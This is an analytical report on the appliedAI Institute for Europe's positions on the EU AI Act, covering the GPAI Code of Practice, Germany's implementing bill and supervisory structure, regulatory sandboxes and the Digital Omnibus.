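KI Bundesverband (2024) was more hesitant. It called rejection risky and asked whether sending a political signal was worth it, but did not directly tell the government to vote yes. It also criticised the law's definition of AI and argued that the surveillance of public spaces was a matter for security policy, two points appliedAI did not raise. Neither organisation commented on the rules for general-purpose AI, so appliedAI's support for the whole package does not show what it thought of those rules.

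On 2 February all 27 member states, including Germany, approved the text. There is no evidence that appliedAI's statement affected Germany's decision. The Council formally adopted the law on 21 May, and Daniel Abbou, managing director of the KI Bundesverband (2024), warned that different national interpretations would harm European AI companies. Fears of such a patchwork persisted after the vote because national authorities would still enforce much of the law.

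### The Institute's view of the Code of Practice

The Institute published its first detailed view of the GPAI rules in 2025, while independent experts were drafting the Code of Practice for the AI Office. *Toward a Code of Practice for GPAI Models that supports Downstream providers* responded to their third draft, of March 2025. This time the Institute spoke only for itself. It also took part in the working groups that advised the drafters, and said it would continue to do so. A year later, Klein and colleagues still described the Institute as a stakeholder to the AI Office on GPAI rules. Neither document specifies which working groups it joined or what it proposed there. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed to the Code, so taking part was not a sign of special access.

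The paper takes the point of view of downstream providers. The appliedAI Institute for Europe argued that in the EU these are mostly startups, smaller companies and public institutions, which depend on largely foreign model providers and have little power to negotiate with them for information. The Institute therefore asked for more duties on model providers to help other companies, so the paper is hard to classify as simply for or against more regulation.

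The draft included a standard form for providers to document their models. The Institute welcomed the form because it would help companies compare models, but objected that some entries, including those on model architecture, data management and energy use, would go only to authorities. A company building a high-risk system might need this information to manage its own risks and comply with the law. If trade secrets or security prevented wider disclosure, the Institute wanted the drafters to explain this publicly.

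The AI Act supports much of this complaint. Annex XII, which lists what model providers must give downstream providers, includes the model's architecture and information about its training data. It does not include energy use, and the Institute did not explain why a company would need that figure to make its product safe. A right to information about architecture and data also leaves open how detailed it must be.

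The Institute doubted the drafters' claim that the safety and security section, which covers models with systemic risk, was friendly to newcomers. It expected compliance to require considerable money and staff, even with some concessions for smaller companies, which would put European model developers at a disadvantage. It also noted that many concessions in the second draft's copyright section were missing from the third.

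The drafters expected the section to apply to only 5 to 15 well-resourced companies at any one time, and the Institute welcomed this statement. If they are right, very few small companies will face these costs. The Institute asked the AI Office to reconsider the burden if the number turned out to be much higher, particularly among European developers. It also agreed in principle that companies that adapt someone else's model should be exempt from the safety rules unless their changes create significant new risks.

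The Institute's sharpest criticism was that the draft's list of systemic risks prioritised "existential" risks and left risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights "for potential consideration". The Institute called this an unacceptable departure from what lawmakers had expected.

"Existential" is a misleading label for the draft's priority list, which covered help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. Some of these could conceivably threaten humanity's survival, but a cyberattack on hospitals would be a disaster without threatening it. The listed risks are also risks to public health and safety, so the draft had not really pushed those concerns aside. The Institute had a stronger case on fundamental rights such as privacy and freedom from discrimination.

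The AI Act can be read either way on this. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk by its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, but requires the risk to be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A recruitment tool can discriminate even if it runs on a small, simple model, and the AI Act already has high-risk rules for such tools. Detailed help with a biological weapon is much more likely to come from a highly capable model, and the model's developer can test for this before anyone builds a product with it. This defence of the draft resembles Bitkom's argument from 2023 that many risks can only be judged once the use is known.

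That defence is difficult to reconcile with the law's introduction, which gives harmful bias, discrimination and threats to democratic values as examples of systemic risk. Lawmakers therefore expected the largest providers to examine at least some of these risks at the level of the model. Several of Parliament's negotiators, together with Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for the Spanish presidency, similarly complained to the Commission that the draft made it voluntary to assess many risks to fundamental rights and democracy, which they had never intended.

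The final Code, published on 10 July 2025, partly addressed the critics' objections. Every provider of a model with systemic risk must still assess the same four risks. But providers must now also look for other systemic risks, considering risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and assess any they identify. A provider can still conclude, for example, that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination. Downstream companies may find it hard to check such a conclusion, because the Code requires providers to publish summaries of their safety reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

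## What has the Institute asked of German and EU authorities since the AI Act passed?

The AI Act applies directly in every member state, but each government decides which authorities enforce it and how much money and staff they get. The law also requires governments to set up test programmes for new AI systems. Since the law came into force in August 2024, the Institute has pressed Germany for uniform, federally led supervision and for more help for small companies and public bodies. It has asked the EU for more time and for lighter duties for small organisations.

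### The 2024 study on German implementation

Most of the Institute's demands of German authorities come from a study that Lajla Fetic wrote for it with Amin Oueslati of The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. According to the Institute's press release, *Nationale Umsetzung des EU AI Acts* (2024), they combined desk research with six months of interviews with specialists from politics, research, business and civil society. Such interviews can reveal practical problems but cannot show how widespread a view is. Fetic and Oueslati found that knowledge of member states' options was uneven and often confined to specialist circles.

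The main proposal was a federal market surveillance authority, which would check whether AI systems comply with the AI Act and could order them off the market. It would be the Commission's main contact in Germany and coordinate the authorities that already supervise particular sectors. It could eventually become a general digital authority that also enforces other digital laws.

Fetic and Oueslati also wanted more outside testing. The provider of a high-risk system must show that it meets the requirements, but in most cases the provider assesses the system itself. They recommended monitoring these self-assessments and extending compulsory outside checks if the assessments proved systematically faulty. Germany could not extend the checks alone, because the AI Act gives the Commission the power to change the procedure. Fetic and Oueslati also recommended financial incentives for small companies,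 startups and public bodies to have their systems tested voluntarily.

The Institute also proposed a code of conduct for firms that sell advice on the AI Act. The code would cover the Institute's parent, the Initiative, which sells such advice.

The last two fields were regulatory sandboxes and fundamental rights impact assessments. Public bodies and some financial companies must complete these assessments before using certain high-risk systems. Fetic and Oueslati suggested that officials, specialists and civil society groups develop the assessment templates together, and that a network of outside experts help public bodies fill them in.

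### What a sandbox should be for

A regulatory sandbox (KI-Reallabor) is a supervised setting in which developers test an AI system together with the authorities. The AI Act as adopted required every member state to have access to at least one by August 2026. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's July 2025 policy brief *Wie können KI-Reallabore ihr Potenzial in der KI-Verordnung entfalten?* (in English, *How can AI regulatory sandboxes realise their potential under the AI Act?*), by Fetic, Demian Niemeyer and Till Klein, sets out how to run them. The three looked at existing and planned sandboxes in Zurich, Norway, the Netherlands, Britain, Singapore and Bulgaria, and spoke to startups and other interested parties.

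Their main argument is that politicians mistake sandboxes for a faster route to compliance. In their view, a sandbox should help authorities and developers work out together how the law applies to something new. They therefore want authorities to admit only systems that are novel, useful to society and legally uncertain.

One of their examples is Avisé Labs, a startup that monitors hospital patients with a sensor in the ear and a smartwatch. Hospitals sometimes move patients out of intensive care early to free beds, and staff on ordinary wards may then miss signs of sepsis. The company needs data from real wards to show that its system works safely, but it has trouble getting into a ward without approval or a proven product. A supervised trial could let it collect that data.

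Fetic, Niemeyer and Klein describe three degrees of freedom that an authority could offer:

- non-binding advice on how the law applies to the system
- a promise not to impose certain penalties during the test, as long as the developer keeps to agreed conditions
- a temporary exemption from a legal duty, where a law allows it.

An authority learns the most about whether a rule is necessary by granting an exemption from it, but the exemption also removes a protection. The paper supports exemptions only if they have a legal basis and safeguards such as supervision and evaluation, and it notes that German law so far contains few clauses that permit them.

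The appliedAI Institute for Europe also wants other companies to learn from the sandboxes. Under the AI Act, a final report becomes public only if both the authority and the participant agree. The Institute would admit only companies that consent to publishing the key findings. This is fair to competitors, who would otherwise miss out on legal advice that the state gave to one company. But it could put off some of the startups that the sandboxes are meant to attract, and the Institute itself lists the disclosure of trade secrets among the barriers. It proposes a standard form with public and confidential parts, which would help only if companies trust the authority to judge correctly what should stay confidential.

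The brief's other main demand is to separate supervision from running the sandbox. Supervisors look for breaches and avoid risk, while a sandbox needs officials who are willing to try things out. Fetic, Niemeyer and Klein therefore want an organisationally independent unit to run the sandbox, with one "lead regulator" to coordinate the other authorities involved.

### Whom the Institute addressed

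Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2026), the AI Act section of the Institute's lobby register entry, lists the recipients of three of the Institute's papers but not the papers' titles.

The Institute's *Wegweiser KI* (2025), which Fetic and Frauke Goll wrote for the incoming federal government, calls for a quick vote on the German law implementing the AI Act, easier access for startups to existing computing centres, and public contracts that small AI companies can win. It rejects both deregulation and rigid rules as a route to success. It may be the ten-page paper of 25 March 2025, since it is about as long.

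| Register number | Date sent | Length | Recipients | Probable identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SG2505140018 | 13 March 2025 | 3 pages | Members of the Bundestag | Unknown |
| SG2505140017 | 25 March 2025 | 10 pages | Members of the Bundestag | Perhaps *Wegweiser KI* |
| SG2606300027 | 3 July 2025 | 15 pages | Members, parliamentary groups and other bodies of the Bundestag; ministries of finance, digital affairs, research and economy | Sandbox brief in German |

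The last paper is probably the German sandbox brief. The Institute probably sent it on the date given and added it to the Lobbyregister almost a year later. The brief is dated July 2025, and its 27 numbered pages, most of them laid out in pairs, make a 15-page file. The paper's register number seems to begin with the date 30 June 2026, and the October 2025 version of the register entry lists only the two older papers. Fetic's statement to the Bundestag of March 2026 is of similar length, but it could be the listed paper only if the listed date were wrong.

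### The German bill and the hearing of March 2026

The federal cabinet adopted the KI-MIG, the bill to implement the AI Act in Germany, on 11 February 2026. The Bundestag's digital committee heard experts on the bill, including Fetic, on 23 March. In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, Fetic (2026) welcomed the bill in general but expected it to give at least a hundred German authorities a part in supervising AI. She noted that Spain and Poland had each named a single central authority.

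The number is so high because the bill builds on existing structures. Besides the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), it involves sectoral authorities, the financial supervisor BaFin, the media authorities of the federal states and further bodies that the states choose. Fetic saw an advantage in using authorities that already exist, because they can start quickly. She would still have preferred one or a few supervisors, as in the 2024 study. But she concluded that this would have meant looking into a treaty with the states, and she did not ask the Bundestag to start again.

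Fetic does not list the authorities or explain how she arrived at the number. The comparison with Spain and Poland probably also overstates the difference, because in every member state the AI Act by default leaves AI in products such as machinery or medical devices to the authorities that already check those products. Germany's particular problem is how much it leaves to its 16 states, especially for sensitive uses of AI by public bodies. Fetic gives the example of an AI system that both the Bavarian justice ministry and an authority in Thuringia use, which should face the same requirements in both places.

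Her remedy was to give the Federal Network Agency more money and a stronger role. It would:

- ensure that all authorities interpret the law in the same way, for instance by issuing guidelines
- collect complaints from across the country, look for patterns in them and publish the results
- lead a formal procedure when authorities disagree about a case.

The procedure for disagreements is the weak point. Fetic's draft wording obliges the authorities to seek a consensus, but it contains no deadline and no rule for who decides if they fail to reach one. Two states could therefore follow the procedure and still treat the same product differently. A company would need a binding decision, and perhaps only the treaty Fetic mentions could give a federal agency the power to make decisions that bind the states.

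Fetic wanted the law to require a lead authority for each sandbox, as the brief had proposed. She also wanted enough funding for real or simulated tests, because legal advice alone would give companies little reason to take part. In the statement, she asked for the Federal Network Agency, which also has supervisory duties, to play a more active part in further sandboxes, but did not repeat the brief's demand for a separate unit.

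#### Fundamental rights and public bodies

Fetic argued that staff who check product safety do not necessarily know how AI affects people's rights in its most sensitive uses, such as policing, migration, border control and the courts. She wanted job descriptions at the Federal Network Agency and in the states to list that knowledge. She also wanted more independence for the KI-Marktüberwachungskammer, a chamber that would oversee sensitive uses of AI in the federal administration. She drafted wording for many of her other proposals but not for this one, so it is unclear what the chamber should be independent of and how.

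She was more lenient about penalties. The bill exempts public bodies from fines, and Fetic welcomed this because the fear of fines might keep authorities from adopting useful AI. She also saw a danger that the rules would go unenforced, and proposed free advice and training for the authorities. But training does not address the problem of an authority that knowingly ignores the rules. In policing and migration, where the state is the user and mistakes can do great harm, the exemption removes one of the few penalties an authority would feel.

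Fetic also asked for a first review of the Federal Network Agency's advice after 12 months instead of three years. The agency would record how long it takes to answer, how many people use its help desk, and how many guidelines and sandbox projects it produces. The number of guidelines is a poor measure, since the agency could publish many without making the law clearer, but Fetic also wanted users to rate the quality of the advice.

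### How others saw the bill

The Federation of German Industries (BDI), by contrast, welcomed that sectoral authorities would remain responsible for AI in regulated products, because they know their field. It agreed with Fetic that the Federal Network Agency needed more qualified staff. The disagreement about structure partly reflects companies' differing experience with supervisors. A machine manufacturer can keep the authority it knows, while a software startup may have to find out which of a hundred authorities is responsible. Fetic recognised both cases and suggested a single point of contact.

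KI Bundesverband (2026) praised the new coordination centre at the Federal Network Agency as a clear contact for startups and smaller firms, but asked for changes to avoid bureaucracy and disadvantages for Germany as a business location. In a later motion on AI policy (Deutscher Bundestag, document 21/6825), one parliamentary group stressed consumer protection, data protection and rules against discrimination. The group also called for strong and independent supervisors, similar to what Fetic wanted for the chamber.

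It is unclear whether the Bundestag adopted any of Fetic's proposals. On 1 July 2026 the Institute's Lobbyregister entry mentioned the cabinet's February decision but no vote in parliament. The Institute writes this description itself, so it does not show how far the bill had come by then.

### A second hearing and the Bavarian accelerator

Fetic returned to the same committee on 20 May 2026 to discuss a bill on sandboxes of every kind, not just those for AI. In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung des Innovations- und Wirtschaftsstandorts Deutschland*, Fetic (2026) objected that lessons from a successful test would go unused for too long, because the bill gave the responsible ministry 12 months after a test just to consider whether the law should change. She wanted to cut this to six months and let other authorities apply for the same exemption as soon as the ministry had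 judged the test a success.

She also asked again for public reports, this time as a requirement, because the draft allowed any participant to block publication. The lead authority would make decisions that bound the other authorities, whereas in March she had proposed only that it coordinate them. The law would treat a ministry whose consent was needed as having agreed unless it refused with reasons within two months. German building law has a similar rule. Her proposal would stop ministries from blocking tests by doing nothing, but it could also let an exemption from a safety rule go ahead because an overworked ministry missed the deadline.

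In both statements Fetic recommended the kind of support that the Institute provides. Bavaria funds the Bayerischer KI-Innovationsbeschleuniger, an accelerator that helps smaller companies, startups and public bodies in the state comply with the AI Act. The Institute leads it and works with two universities in Munich and one in Nuremberg. In March Fetic asked the federal government to integrate and scale up existing support, and the accelerator was her only example. In May she argued that authorities need outside help to set up sandboxes. The accelerator was developing such services at the time.

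Fetic disclosed the connection in a footnote each time. Using an existing programme may well be cheaper than building a new one. But the March statement gives no figures on how many organisations the accelerator has helped or what they gained, so the committee could not judge whether it should be expanded. In the same statement, Fetic asks the Federal Network Agency to collect this kind of information about the agency's own advice.

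### The Digital Omnibus

The Institute also took a position on the Digital Omnibus, the package of changes to EU digital law that the Commission proposed in November 2025. In a March 2026 paper, Klein and colleagues supported delaying the high-risk rules. The technical standards and the Commission's guidance were late, and many member states had not yet named their authorities. They asked for fixed dates because companies could not plan around a deadline that depended on when the standards were ready. The EU later adopted the dates they asked for, which the Commission had earlier proposed as the latest possible ones.

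They also wanted to delay some of the transparency rules, including the duty to label deepfakes. The proposals under discussion gave six extra months only to providers of generative AI systems already on the market. Klein and colleagues wanted to delay the rules until 2 February 2027 for everyone, including companies that use such systems, because the official guidance would arrive only weeks before the rules applied.

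Klein and colleagues urged the EU not to rush changes to the content of the law. They argued that changes to product safety law or data protection needed proper analysis, and that "quick-fixes" could do more harm than good. But in the same paper they asked for several substantive changes, including lighter duties for small municipalities and for small companies that only use high-risk AI. They also called on the negotiators to specify which duties each group would be spared, so that the relief did not amount to "simplification-washing".

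The AI Act requires providers to enter a system in an EU database if it falls under a high-risk heading but they consider it harmless. Some negotiators wanted to drop this requirement. Klein and colleagues feared that more systems would then be misclassified, so they suggested that providers give their reasons to prospective customers instead. This would help customers who want to avoid buying a high-risk system by mistake. It is a weaker check than the database, though, because customers, like providers, have less work if a system is not classed as high-risk, and a rejected job applicant or a journalist would have no entry to look up.

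In the paper, Klein and colleagues also supported dropping the duty on companies to make sure their staff understand AI. They said it had created a market in overpriced and partly fraudulent courses, but cited no evidence of how common these were. If the duty stayed, they wanted the law to make clear that a lack of training alone would not lead to a fine. They still considered such knowledge essential and called for large-scale education, which is one of the Institute's own activities.

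Klein and colleagues mention earlier replies to consultations but don't name the consultations, so it is hard to tell which ones the Institute answered. In the sandbox brief, the Institute recommended that the detailed EU rules for sandboxes, which the Commission had not yet issued, allow tests with real data and real users. It is unclear from the brief whether the Institute also submitted this advice to a formal consultation.
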